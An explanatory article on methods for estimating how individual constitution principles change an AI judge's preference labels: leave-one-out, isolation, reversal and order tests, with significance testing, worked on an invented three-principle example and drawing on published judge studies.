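# Measuring how much each constitution principle changes an AI judge's preference labels

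## How a constitution produces preference labels, and what a principle's effect is

A constitution is a written list of principles that developers give a language model to guide its judgements. One of its main uses is to produce preference labels. A language model acting as a judge reads a user's prompt and two candidate responses, applies one or more of the principles, and labels one response as better. Another model is then trained on many thousands of these labels, so a principle affects that model largely by changing the labels.

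A judge that has read twenty principles returns only "A" or "B", so the drafter cannot tell from the label whether a particular principle mattered. Researchers can estimate a principle's effect by altering the constitution and running the judge again. They can remove the principle, give the judge that principle alone, move it up or down the list, or average its effect over many subsets of the principles. The last method uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors. No published study appears to have computed Shapley values for a real constitution that a judge reads whole before giving a single verdict. The closest evidence comes from studies of judges that work through checklists and of principles recovered from preference data.

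### From a prompt to a label

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. Bai and colleagues kept the human comparisons for helpfulness but had a language model make the harm comparisons, which crowdworkers had previously made.

1. The assistant model receives a prompt, usually one that tries to draw out harmful behaviour, and generates two responses.
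2. The judge receives the conversation, a principle worded as a question or an instruction, and the two responses marked (A) and (B).
3. The researchers read off the probability that the judge assigns to each letter as its answer and rescale the two numbers so that they sum to one.
4. A preference model, a separate network that gives any response a score, learns to reproduce those numbers.
5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant so that its responses earn higher scores.

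*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the procedure statistically as replacing a human's probability of preferring one response with an AI's. This can work well. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) trained some assistants on AI labels and others on human labels, and human evaluators had no significant preference between the results on summaries or helpful dialogue. On harmless dialogue, the evaluators rated 88% of responses harmless after training on AI labels and 76% after training on human labels.

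A judge can give a soft label, such as 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, instead of a single letter. Bai and colleagues got much better results from soft labels than from rounding them to 1 and 0. When the judge reasoned in writing first, its probabilities tended to be close to 0 or 1. Limiting the probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6 improved the trained model. Under that limit, a principle that completely reverses the judge's verdict moves the training target only from 0.6 to 0.4, so counting reversed labels doesn't measure how strongly a principle affects the trained model.

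The method also uses the constitution in an earlier stage, where the model criticises and rewrites its own responses using randomly drawn principles. A principle that changes no labels may still affect the assistant through this stage, and an estimate based on the labels will miss that effect.

### One principle per comparison, or the whole list

In the original method, Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles and gave the judge one, drawn at random, for each comparison, rather than the whole constitution. Evenly distributed draws would have assigned each principle to about 11,400 of the 182,831 harmlessness comparisons. The worked examples at the top of the judge's prompt used their own independently drawn principles, so other principles also had some influence on the labels. Bai and colleagues reported that mixing principles made the preference model notably more robust than using one principle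 throughout, though they described this as a qualitative finding. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2023) described the same practice for the company's commercial assistant, with a list of 58 principles. If draws from that list were evenly distributed, each principle would apply to less than 2% of the comparisons.

Random drawing makes a principle's effect fairly easy to locate, because a log of the draws shows which principle governed each label, and a principle doesn't affect the labels governed by others. However, the judge never has to weigh two principles against each other. A single-verdict judge reads all the principles at once and returns one label, so it has to settle every conflict between them in that label. A principle can then affect the label by changing how the judge interprets the other principles, and no log records this effect.

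In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles with a long explanatory document. Claude uses this document for several purposes, including ranking possible responses for training. Anthropic did not say in the announcement how much of the document Claude reads for each ranking. To measure the effect of "a principle" in such a text, a researcher would first have to decide where each principle begins and ends.

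Another option is to average each label over all the principles. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) noted that this might give better data, but they drew principles at random as before and left averaging to future work because of the computation required. Their constitution of general principles had nine entries, all variations on doing what is best for humanity, and they applied it to 97,706 prompts with a pair of responses each. Judging every pair under every principle would have taken about 879,000 judgements, compared with 97,706 for random drawing.

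That averaging would have given the same label, on average, as drawing a principle at random, but without the randomness of the draw. The judge would still have applied each of the nine principles separately, rather than being given the whole list at once. Averaging would also have produced a label for every pair under every principle, which would be useful for measuring each principle's effect.

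### Why a drafter would want to know

People who propose a principle have the best reason to ask about its effect. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 US adults what rules an AI chatbot should follow. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers cut the statements to 275, kept those that people across the opinion groups agreed on, merged duplicates, and reworded the rest as instructions for a judge. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They then trained one model on this public constitution and another on Anthropic's, holding everything else fixed.

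The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, and Huang and colleagues suggested that the public constitution's emphasis on accessibility might explain it. Their experiment cannot confirm this, because it compared whole constitutions rather than isolating those few clauses. The choice of prompts also gives some reason to doubt the explanation. They generated the response pairs for both models from the same set of harmful prompts, and they wrote afterwards that prompts tailored to the public principles might have been better. A principle can change a label only on pairs where it applies (the share of such pairs is its coverage). If few pairs contained responses that differed in how well they served disabled users, the accessibility clause had few chances to change a label.

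Huang and colleagues also said that they had no direct measure of whether a model adheres to its constitution, and that they had left the trade-offs between conflicting principles to the model. A year later, *C3AI* (2025) said that the extent to which a trained model follows a specific principle had still not been investigated. Whether a clause changed any label is a more modest question, about a step before training. A participant whose clause changed no labels would know that, after the voting, merging and rewording, it had no effect on the training comparisons.

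Reading a judge's preference labels does not show how much each principle affected them, because several principles, some of them in conflict, can fit the same label equally well. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an example from human annotation. A user wrote a sentence containing nonsense words, and both responses politely asked for clarification. The annotator preferred the longer response, which named the words it could not interpret. The annotator's written reasons were about tone, since the shorter response came across as a little snarky and dismissive, but an onlooker would guess that the annotator valued detail. There is no reason to expect an AI judge's labels to be more revealing, so measuring a principle's effect requires changing the constitution and observing how the labels change.

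### The payoff, with an invented example

Suppose the judge receives only the principles in some subset S and labels a fixed set of response pairs. The payoff v(S) is a number computed from those labels. With n principles there are 2ⁿ subsets, including the empty set and the full constitution. A principle's effect is always a difference between payoffs, and estimation methods differ in which payoffs they subtract.

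A small example with invented figures is used throughout. The constitution has three principles: H (avoid harm), S (put safety first, a near-duplicate of H) and C (answer directly). S names a principle here, but in the general expression v(S) it means any subset of the principles. The judge labels 100 pairs of responses. In each pair, one response is more cautious than the other, and the payoff is the percentage of pairs in which the judge prefers the more cautious one.

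| Principles in the judge's prompt | Invented payoff: % of pairs where the judge prefers the more cautious response |
|---|---|
| none | 40 |
| H | 70 |
| S | 70 |
| C | 30 |
| H and S | 72 |
| H and C | 60 |
| S and C | 60 |
| H, S and C | 64 |

The whole constitution raises the payoff from 40 to 64, a gain of 24 points to account for. H and S each raise it a lot alone but hardly more when used together, as near-duplicate principles would.

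The table also shows why it matters how the judge labels pairs. If the judge drew one of the three principles at random for each pair, the expected payoff would be the average of 70, 70 and 30, or about 57. When the judge reads all three together, the payoff is 64. The principles and pairs are the same in both cases, so the seven-point gap comes entirely from how the principles combine in one prompt. An effect measured under random drawing therefore does not carry over to a single-verdict judge, and vice versa.

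### What to measure

The percentage of cautious choices is one possible payoff. Anyone who has the labels can compute three others, and the same principle can appear to matter a lot under one payoff and not at all under another.

To find out whether a principle has any effect, a researcher can define the payoff of a subset S as the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same label with S as with the full constitution. The full constitution scores 100% by definition, or slightly less if the judge is rerun, since judges sometimes answer an identical prompt differently. Removing one principle from it lowers the score by the share of labels that change, which is the flip rate. The measure treats the full constitution's labels as the standard, whether or not they are good. It also ignores the direction of changes, so a principle that makes ten labels more cautious scores the same as one that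 makes ten labels less cautious.

For a single comparison, the natural payoff is the judge's probability of choosing response A, because it captures changes that a count of labels misses. A principle that raises the probability from 0.55 to 0.90 doesn't flip the label, but it does change the soft label on which the preference model trains. Averaged over a large set of pairs, however, this payoff is a poor measure of a principle's effect. Which response is called A is usually arbitrary, so the upward and downward shifts tend to cancel.

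Hu, Chau and colleagues worked out the mathematics of such signed payoffs in *Explaining Preferences with Shapley Values* (2022), for models that predict the winner of a pairwise contest. Their method, PREF-SHAP, explains a predicted preference by the features of the two items, and its payoff changes sign when the items swap places. They showed that treating the left and right items' features as separate inputs breaks this sign rule and gives the same feature two different scores depending on the item's position.

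A principle resembles what Hu and colleagues call a context variable, because it applies to both responses and is not a feature of either. An example is the playing surface in a tennis match, which both players share but which may still favour one of them. Hu and colleagues give contexts their own payoff, and a second one for a context's average influence over many matches. Their summary table lists four questions, each with a separate payoff. A tennis match must be played on some surface, so PREF-SHAP averages over the possible values of a missing variable, whereas a principle can be removed from the judge's prompt.

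When the judge is meant to stand in for people, its labels are usually scored by their agreement with human labels. Lee and colleagues round the judge's soft label to whichever response has the higher probability, score it 1 if a human annotator chose the same response and 0 if not, and average the scores over the data. A principle that raises this average brings the judge closer to the annotators, but whether that is an improvement depends on the annotators. Bai and colleagues believed their earlier human data had rewarded evasive answers because workers had picked the more harmless response. A principle against evasiveness could well have lowered agreement with those labels while doing what its drafters wanted.

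The share of labels favouring a named property, as in the invented example, is a useful measure for a drafter who has a particular behaviour in mind. Someone must first mark which response in each pair has more of the property. The change in this share is easy to interpret and shows whether a principle makes the judge favour the property more or less often, but it misses other changes to the labels. For example, a principle about brevity might flip a third of the labels without changing the percentage of cautious choices.

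Four measures of a principle's effect can give different numbers for the same flipped labels, and all four can be correct. Suppose adding the last principle to a constitution flips 12 labels out of 100. The match with the full constitution's labels then rises by 12 points. Six flips go to the more cautious response and six to the less cautious one, so the cautious share doesn't change. Eight flips bring the judge into agreement with the human annotator and four do the reverse, so agreement with humans rises by 4 points. Five flips go to the response marked A and seven to B, so the share of verdicts for A falls by 2 points.

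Real results also show that the effect of changing a constitution can depend on the measure used. Kundu and colleagues trained two preference models on the same questions and response pairs, but with different labels. One set of labels came from principles aimed at specific traits, such as a stated desire for power, and the other came from general principles about the good of humanity. The model trained with the specific principles scored slightly higher on tests of those traits, while the model trained with the general principles scored higher on two broader tests, one of harmlessness and one that also covered helpfulness and honesty. These results compare whole constitutions rather than single principles, and the scores are for the trained preference models rather than the labels.

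A published percentage doesn't show how many label changes cancelled out. In the invented table, adding C to H lowers the payoff from 70 to 60. Ten labels moving from the cautious response to the other would produce this drop, but so would forty moving that way and thirty moving in the opposite direction. The two payoffs therefore show only that the flip rate is between 10% and 70%. The flip rate itself counts every changed label, including changes that come from the judge's own inconsistency. Both measures can be computed from the same stored labels, so a study should report both.

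### The judge with no constitution

The payoff of the empty set, v(empty), is the judge's preference before it reads any principles. In the invented example, the judge picks the more cautious response on 40 of 100 pairs. That inclination comes from its training, and the principles' effects are added to it. If the judge would have done what a principle says anyway, the principle will score close to zero. The score measures only what the principle adds for this judge, so a low score doesn't contradict a drafter who thinks the principle is the most important sentence in the document.

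Measuring v(empty) requires replacing the principle with a neutral question, because in the prompts of Bai and colleagues the principle often was the question. In one, the judge is asked which response is less harmful and told to choose what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say. Without the principle, the judge would have two responses but no question to answer. The wording of the replacement matters. "Which response is better?" leaves the standard to the judge, whereas "Which response is less harmful?" reintroduces H. If the prompt includes worked examples, any principles in them must be removed too.

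In the published comparisons, the "Base" prompt of Lee and colleagues is the closest to an empty constitution. It essentially asks which response is better. They compared it with a "Detailed" prompt resembling the instructions that human annotators receive, all of which the judge read at once. The detailed prompt improved agreement with human labels on only some tasks. On the others, the judge seems to have matched the annotators about as well using its own preference as it did following the written instructions, although the detailed instructions may have flipped labels in both directions without changing overall agreement.

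### Running both orders

A judge's verdict can also depend on which response comes first. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) defines a position flip as a change in the judge's preferred response when the two responses swap places, and notes that finding one normally requires judging the pair twice. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of responses that contain advertising, eight judges each evaluated the same pairs in both orders. On average, 31.40% of their decisions were inconsistent between the two orders, and even the most consistent judge averaged 24.36%.

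Judges differ widely in position bias. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimated it for three judges on a collection of text summaries, using a scale where zero means no bias and negative values mean the judge favours whichever response comes second. The estimates were about −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude-Haiku-4.5. Claude-Haiku-4.5 was inconsistent on 908 comparisons, and in 794 of these it chose the second response both times.

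Suppose a judge always picks the second response, and the experimenter shows each pair in one fixed order. The percentage of cautious choices is then just the percentage of pairs in which the cautious response came second. It is the same for every subset of principles, so every principle appears to have no effect. A weaker bias distorts the measurement less, mostly on close pairs, where a principle is also most likely to change the verdict.

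The usual remedy, used by Lee and colleagues, is to run every pair in both orders and average the two sets of probabilities. The judge that always picks the second response then gets 0.5 on every pair, which shows the experimenter that its choices reflect no preference between the responses themselves. If the judge gives letters instead of probabilities, a pair can count as one cautious choice when the judge picks the cautious response in both orders and as half a choice when it does so in one. Shuffling the order at random takes half as many calls to the judge and removes the bias from an average over many pairs, but it leaves individual labels unreliable, and flip rates depend on those labels. With both orders, the eight payoffs in the invented table, at 100 pairs each, would take 1,600 calls.

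## Removing, moving or reversing one principle

The most direct way to estimate a principle's effect is to delete it and count the labels that change. Researchers call this leave-one-out. For a principle j, it works as follows:

1. Fix the judge, its settings, the response pairs and the wording around the list.
2. Label every pair with the full constitution, in both response orders, and average the two results into one label per pair.
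3. Delete principle j and leave the rest of the text as it was.
4. Label the same pairs again in the same way.
5. Count the labels that moved to the more cautious response and the labels that moved away from it. The two counts added together give the flip rate, and the difference between them gives the signed change in the payoff.
6. Put principle j back and repeat the procedure for the next principle.

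With n principles, this takes n + 1 passes over the data. Twenty principles take 21 passes, whereas running every subset would take more than a million.

The leave-one-out effect of a principle is the payoff with all the principles minus the payoff without that one. In the invented example, the full constitution scores 64. Removing either H or S alone lowers the score to 60, so each has an effect of +4. Removing C alone raises it to 72, so the effect of C is −8.

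Each number predicts the result of one edit. A drafter who deletes C from this list should expect eight more cautious choices per hundred pairs, and one who deletes H should expect four fewer. The numbers add up to zero, although the constitution raises the payoff by 24 points, so they can't be read as shares of its total effect. H scores only +4 because S, which has nearly the same effect, stays in the list. Deleting both would lower the payoff by 34 points. H's score also depends on which other principles are in the list. In a constitution containing only H and C, deleting H would lower the payoff by 30 points.

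### What else a deletion changes

Deleting a principle also shortens the prompt, moves later principles up one place and renumbers them. If a later principle refers to "principle 4", the reference may now point to the wrong text. Any of these side effects could flip labels, and the experimenter would wrongly attribute the flips to the content of the deleted principle.

Some evidence suggests that judges respond to numbering. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbers on scoring scales, kept the description of each level, and converted the resulting scores back. Across 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, the converted scores never matched the originals better than a second run with the original scale did, and every judge was affected at least somewhat. Those numbers were scores, which carry meaning for a judge, so renumbering principle 5 as principle 4 probably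 matters less, and listing the principles as bullet points avoids the problem.

A researcher can hold length and position steady by replacing the principle with neutral filler of about the same length, but truly neutral filler is hard to find. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had judges read a written policy and label records of an AI agent's actions as safe or unsafe. Adding irrelevant metadata to the policy, such as version numbers and review committee notes, flipped between 2.5% and 10.5% of the verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate, but it also changed 6.8% of its verdicts when given an identical prompt, so perhaps only a third of its flips came from the metadata.

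Filler that looks like a principle may be worse. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) studied judges that score a response on several criteria in one reply. With criteria from unrelated conversations added, the judge Qwen3-32B kept all its original scores for only 20% of answers to research questions. This measure is strict, since one changed score out of seven or eight counts as a mismatch, but the result is a good reason to try two or three different fillers and check that the results agree.

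Plain deletion is also worth reporting because it is the edit a drafter would make. If deleting the principle and replacing it with filler have about the same effect, changes in length and position probably contributed little to that effect.

Some labels change even when the prompt doesn't, so the researcher also needs to rerun the judge with the full constitution unchanged. Weng and colleagues ran each original prompt three times and subtracted the flip rate between these runs from the flip rate after each rewrite of the policy. Without the subtraction, GPT-5.4-mini would have looked like their least stable judge, with 7% to 9% of its verdicts changing after each rewrite that preserved the meaning. With it, about one percentage point remained. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reran only a random 10% of its items, which takes less compute but gives a rougher estimate.

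### Moving a principle

Moving a principle to another place in the list without changing its wording is a separate test, which measures the effect of order. That effect should be zero if the principles are meant to have equal standing. But if the constitution gives earlier principles precedence, moving one changes the constitution's meaning, so the labels should change.

The most detailed measurements come from judges that score several criteria at once. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) asked six open-weight models to score stories on six criteria and news summaries on four. They rotated the list of criteria forwards and backwards so that each criterion appeared equally often in each position. They tested each judge on each criterion, and in 58 of the 60 tests the score depended on the criterion's position. The score gap between a criterion's best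 and worst positions averaged 0.21 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale, depending on the judge and dataset, and the largest gap was 0.80.

It is unclear how much these shifts would change preference labels, because a judge comparing two responses reads the same list for both, and a shift that raises both scores equally leaves the preference unchanged. Xu and colleagues have some evidence that the shifts are unequal. They ranked four responses to the same prompt using either a fixed order or an average over several orders, and the top response differed between the two methods on 15% to 41% of prompts. However, this test appears to have reordered the descriptions of the scores from 1 to 5 rather than the criteria. A fixed order also tends to produce whole-number scores with many ties, so some of the differences may come from how the researchers broke them.

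Weng and colleagues' judges are closer to a single-verdict judge, since they read a whole policy and return one verdict. In one rewrite, the researchers moved exceptions from the clauses they qualified to a section at the front. Three annotators had to agree that the meaning was the same. After subtracting the flips that occurred when the unchanged policy was rerun, the rewrite flipped 9.1% of verdicts for DeepSeek-V3.2, 6.6% for Gemini-3-Flash, 6.4% for Claude-Haiku-4.5 and 2.7% for GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-5.6 Sol, the only frontier model they tested, showed no excess flips. Stronger judges may therefore be less sensitive to order, though one model is weak evidence. Separating exceptions from their clauses also changes the text more than moving a whole principle does, and Weng and colleagues accept that it may change which obligation stands out.

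Order effects of this size could easily account for most of a leave-one-out effect. Suppose H comes first in the invented list. Deleting it moves S and C up one place, and if that shift alone lowers the payoff by 3 points, only 1 of the 4 points credited to H comes from its content.

To reduce this problem, the researcher can average over several random orders of the principles. For each order, the judge labels the pairs once with the full list and once without principle j, with the other principles in the same sequence. Simple random shuffling seems to be good enough. When Xu and colleagues compared it with balanced rotations of the criteria, the correlations with human scores never differed by more than 0.02. A few orders may also be enough. When Xu and colleagues shuffled score descriptions, among the judges that improved, three orders gave roughly two-thirds of the improvement that ten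 gave.

The average over shuffled orders is the better estimate of the effect of a principle's content. But if the judge always reads the constitution in its published order, a drafter deciding whether to delete a principle needs to know its effect in that order.

### Testing the changed labels

A signed change of 8 points on 100 pairs could be due to chance. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no outcomes, checks this using only the labels that changed. If deleting a principle doesn't favour either direction overall, each changed label is as likely to move towards the cautious response as away from it. The test calculates the probability that fair coin flips would split at least as unevenly as the changed labels did.

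If b labels change in one direction and c in the other, and b is the smaller number, the exact two-sided probability is

p = 2 × [C(b+c, 0) + C(b+c, 1) + … + C(b+c, b)] / 2^(b+c)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. When the two counts are equal, p is 1.

Suppose deleting principle C from the invented constitution changes 12 labels, 10 towards the more cautious response and 2 away from it. The payoff rises by 8 points, as before, and the formula gives p = 2 × (1 + 12 + 66) / 4,096, or about 0.04. If deleting H changes 10 labels, 3 towards the cautious response and 7 away from it, the payoff falls by 4 points and p is about 0.34. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time. The value of p depends on the number of changed labels as well as the difference between the two directions. If the 8-point rise for C had come from 40 changed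 labels, split 24 to 16, p would be about 0.27.

*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a very lopsided split. A judge checked whether responses were faithful to their sources, first with no checklist and then with ten generic checks. Of the 80 responses that human annotators had marked as faithful, 29 changed from pass to fail in one run when the checklist was added, and 34 did in the other. No response changed from fail to pass in either run, and p was below one in 100 million in each. This was the effect of a whole checklist, and a single principle will rarely produce such a clear result.

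At the other extreme, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares two language models on the same test questions. Exactly one model was right on 241 questions, but the models' total numbers of correct answers differed by only one. McNemar's test would find no significant difference in accuracy, even though the models clearly behave differently. The test would also miss a principle that flips many labels in both directions in nearly equal numbers.

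*Instability Floors* (2026), a paper on audits of clinical AI agents, warns of this weakness. The researcher should therefore also compare the number of flips with the number from an unchanged rerun, to see whether the principle has any effect. The paper also explains that McNemar's test remains valid for an inconsistent judge that has run only once under each condition, because if the deletion has no effect, inconsistency is equally likely to flip a label in either direction. However, the cases must be independent, and several response pairs built from the same prompt may not be.

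Testing many principles also raises the chance of a false positive. If twenty principles have no effect and the researcher tests each at the usual 0.05 threshold, about one could appear significant by chance. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), a study of multiple-choice tests, ran 36 comparisons on each benchmark and used Holm's correction, which sets a stricter threshold for the smallest p-value and relaxes it step by step for the others. With three principles, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05 / 3, or about 0.017. Principle C's p-value of 0.04 is above that, so 100 pairs are too few to establish even the largest effect in the invented example. With 500 pairs and the same proportions, its p-value would be well below the threshold.

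### Reversing a principle

Researchers can delete a principle to test whether the labels depend on its presence, or reverse it to test whether the judge follows its meaning. To reverse a principle, they rewrite it to ask for the opposite, such as changing "choose the less evasive response" to "choose the more evasive response", and run the judge again. A judge that follows the text should swap its preference on every pair where the two responses differ in evasiveness, provided no other principle interferes.

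*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of reversing a criterion, using 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by clinicians for each conversation. Models from the Gemma and LLaMA families wrote the responses, and a judge decided whether each response met one criterion. Another model, Mistral-7B, then reversed the criterion's meaning, and the judge assessed the same response again. Its verdict changed in only 16.8% of cases for Gemma's responses and 32.2% for LLaMA's. Both figures appear to describe a single judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A few passages in the paper call Gemma and LLaMA judges, but its description of the set-up says they wrote the responses.

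The judge may have mostly ignored what the criterion asked for, but these numbers don't establish that, because a response can legitimately fail both a criterion and its opposite. If one version asks for the correct starting dose of a drug and the other asks for an incorrect dose, a response that gives no dose fails both. Nearly all the unchanged verdicts were "violated" both times (824 of 832 for Gemma's responses and 646 of 677 for LLaMA's). Bagaria and colleagues inspected the reversed criteria by hand to confirm that the meaning had been inverted, but didn't report how many they rejected or how many responses could fail both versions.

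The test could also make the judge look more responsive than it was, because it counted any change of verdict as the expected reversal, including random ones. The paper lists a temperature of 1.0 for its model queries, a fairly high randomness setting, and does not report repeating the queries unchanged to measure how many verdicts changed by chance.

The same researchers also kept the criterion fixed and changed the response. Mistral-7B wrote one response to meet the criterion and another to violate it. The judge's verdicts differed in the right direction for 186 of 493 pairs and in the wrong direction for 88. Either this small judge was unreliable even with an unaltered criterion, or Mistral-7B often didn't write the response it was supposed to. Either way, the reversal results are weak evidence about how stronger judges treat a constitution.

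More recent judges responded much more clearly when Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one covering the same risks. Between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge. Across five judges, 516 verdicts changed, all but one from unsafe to safe, as the new policy implied, so these verdicts clearly depended on the policy. But the researchers rewrote the whole policy, and their sample contained unusually many ambiguous cases, so reversing one principle in a long list would probably change far fewer labels.

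Pairwise comparison removes part of the difficulty in Bagaria and colleagues' test, because the judge has to choose one response and cannot fail both. The researcher still has to leave out pairs where the responses don't differ on the principle. If the researcher reverses a safety principle, a judge trained to avoid harm might refuse to choose the more harmful response, even though it follows the original principle carefully. Weakening the principle instead, as in the change from strict to lenient, may avoid this.

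### Three causes of a zero effect

When deleting a principle doesn't change the judge's labels, the judge may be ignoring it, another principle may already have the same effect, or the judge may follow the principle by default. If the principle applies to at least some of the pairs, testing the judge with only that principle, and separately with only its reverse, can help distinguish these causes.

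| Cause of the zero effect | Principle alone, compared with no constitution | Reversed principle alone, compared with the original alone |
|---|---|---|
| The judge ignores the text | No change | No change |
| Another principle covers it | Labels change | Labels change |
| The judge already behaves that way | Little or no change | Labels change |

A researcher should test the reversed principle alone because its duplicates would make the result ambiguous. If the researcher reverses H but leaves its duplicate S in the list, the judge receives two contradictory instructions, and an unchanged label may only mean that the judge followed S.

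Bagaria and colleagues' judge saw one criterion at a time, so no other criterion could have kept the verdict the same when that one was reversed. A judge that follows the text also can't keep its verdict merely because it already agreed with the original criterion, since the reversed one asks for the opposite. An unchanged verdict is therefore evidence that the judge ignored the text or let its own inclination override it, provided the reversal was sound and the response couldn't fail both versions. The published figures don't show how many of the unchanged verdicts meet those conditions.

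In Asgari and colleagues' results on summaries of conversations, the judge plausibly did most of what the checklist required even without being given it. Without the checklist, the judge caught 76.0% of the summaries that human annotators had marked as inconsistent with their source. Adding three checks raised this only to 77.4%. The checks did change the judge's labels, since the share of consistent summaries it passed fell from 91.1% to 86.3%.

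A judge's own preferences also affect its labels when a constitution leaves a conflict unresolved. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) points out that a judge can agree with a human evaluator even when the written criteria don't determine a winner, for instance when one response is safer, the other is more concise, and the criteria don't rank the two qualities. The judge then settles the trade-off itself, and deleting either criterion might leave the label unchanged because the judge's own weighting already favoured the same response. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) reports that different judges can produce different labels from the same constitution, and attributes some of a judge's accuracy to its own implicit policy. A principle that has no effect on one judge's labels may therefore change another's.

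## Judging by one principle at a time

Leave-one-out gives H a low score because its near-duplicate S stays in the prompt. Isolation avoids this by removing every principle except the one under study. The judge labels all the pairs with that principle alone, then labels them again with no principles, and the researcher subtracts one payoff from the other:

isolation effect of principle j = v({j}) − v(empty)

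The precautions and the number of passes, n + 1, are the same as for leave-one-out.

| Principle | Isolation effect | Leave-one-out effect |
|---|---|---|
| H (avoid harm) | 70 − 40 = +30 | 64 − 60 = +4 |
| S (put safety first) | 70 − 40 = +30 | 64 − 60 = +4 |
| C (answer directly) | 30 − 40 = −10 | 64 − 72 = −8 |
| Sum | +50 | 0 |

The whole constitution raises the payoff by 24 points. The isolation effects add up to about twice that, because those for H and S each include the effect that the two principles share. The leave-one-out effects exclude most of that shared effect.

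C gets nearly the same score from both methods because it lowers the payoff by 8 to 10 points whichever other principles are present. A wide gap between a principle's two scores, like H's, suggests that the other principles change its effect. Running both methods on twenty principles takes 42 passes.

Isolation suits the original Constitutional AI method, which draws one principle at random for each pair. In the example, dropping C would raise the expected payoff under random drawing from about 57 to 70, and a single-verdict judge's payoff from 64 to 72. The isolation figures predict the size of the change only under random drawing.

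A principle about medical doses is irrelevant to a pair of poems. If the judge still has to choose A or B, it uses its own preference, which should be the same as with no constitution, so the pair cancels out in the subtraction. Apart from random changes, then, an isolation effect can't exceed the principle's coverage, the share of pairs it applies to. H's +30 would require H to apply to at least 30 of the 100 pairs. Researchers can measure coverage directly by giving the judge a third option, "not applicable".

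### Coverage, accuracy and the voting step

Votes of this kind are central to *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024), which runs Constitutional AI in reverse. The method starts from pairs that already have preference labels and searches for a short constitution that would let a judge reproduce those labels.

1. A language model sees a labelled pair and proposes principles that could explain the choice.
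2. A clustering algorithm groups principles with similar meanings.
3. The method keeps one principle from each group, chosen at random.
4. A judge reads each pair with several of the remaining principles and answers separately for each one: first response, second response or not relevant.
5. The method discards principles that gave more wrong answers than right ones and principles that were relevant to fewer than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the others by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top few.

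In the fourth step, the judge sees several principles at once, which uses fewer tokens than separate calls but isolates each principle only loosely. Findeis and colleagues acknowledged that when a judge answers for several principles in one list, its answers can influence one another, but they expected this to be less of a problem for comparisons than for scores.

Two percentages summarise the votes for a principle. Coverage is the share that are A or B rather than "not applicable", and accuracy is the share of those that match the reference label. Accuracy alone can mislead, since a principle that applies to three pairs and gets all three right scores 100%. The ranking rule combines the two percentages. With N comparisons,

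correct votes − incorrect votes = N × coverage × (2 × accuracy − 1)

A principle that is right half the time scores zero however widely it applies, and one that is usually wrong gets a negative score.

Findeis and colleagues also used the votes to look for biases in human preferences. They had GPT-4o-mini vote on 5,115 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The last column below applies the formula to some of their results.

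| "Select the response that…" | Coverage | Accuracy | Correct minus incorrect, per 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| is overly lengthy and lacks brevity | 97.1% | 57.1% | +13.8 |
| provides a numbered list format | 45.5% | 62.3% | +11.2 |
| presents a definitive stance without nuance | 11.4% | 57.1% | +1.6 |
| is overly general and vague | 9.6% | 26.8% | −4.5 |
| is more concise and structured | 95.5% | 42.9% | −13.6 |

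The principle about numbered lists is more accurate than the one about length but scores lower, because it applies to fewer than half as many pairs. The principles about length and concision are nearly opposite, and their scores almost mirror each other.

Findeis and colleagues say that a high score doesn't show that the annotators followed the principle. Few people would deliberately choose a response for being too long, but a preference for detail could produce the same votes. The same caution applies when an AI judge provides the reference labels.

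Unlike isolation, accuracy also doesn't subtract the judge's no-principle baseline. In the invented example, the judge picks the cautious response on 40 of the 100 pairs when given no principles and on 64 when given all three. If the 64 include all 40, the two sets of labels match on 76 pairs. A principle whose votes match the whole-list labels 76% of the time may therefore have contributed nothing.

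Findeis and colleagues' results on AlpacaEval, a set of human preferences between responses to instructions, show why a judge given a constitution should be compared with the same judge without one. On the original labels, GPT-4o did about as well with a generated constitution as when it was simply asked for the better output. The researchers then reversed every label and generated new constitutions. Agreement with the reversed labels rose from 27% without a constitution to 66% with one on 65 test pairs, and from 34% to 61% on a larger test of 324 pairs. The constitutions changed many labels when they contradicted the judge's default preferences, but a constitution that matched those preferences could fit the data well and still add almost nothing.

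When Findeis and colleagues skipped the voting and filtering steps, the constitutions reproduced the labels less well on all four datasets. On the two with reversed preferences, the judge did no better than guessing. This supports using votes to select principles as a whole, but it doesn't show that any single principle's score is right.

Labels with known causes also provide some evidence. Findeis and colleagues built three small datasets from rules such as "prefer cats over dogs", with ten pairs for each rule, and the method often recovered principles close to the originals. But each pair illustrated one rule, so the test didn't involve weighing principles against each other, as a judge that gives a single verdict must do.

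### From separate votes to one label

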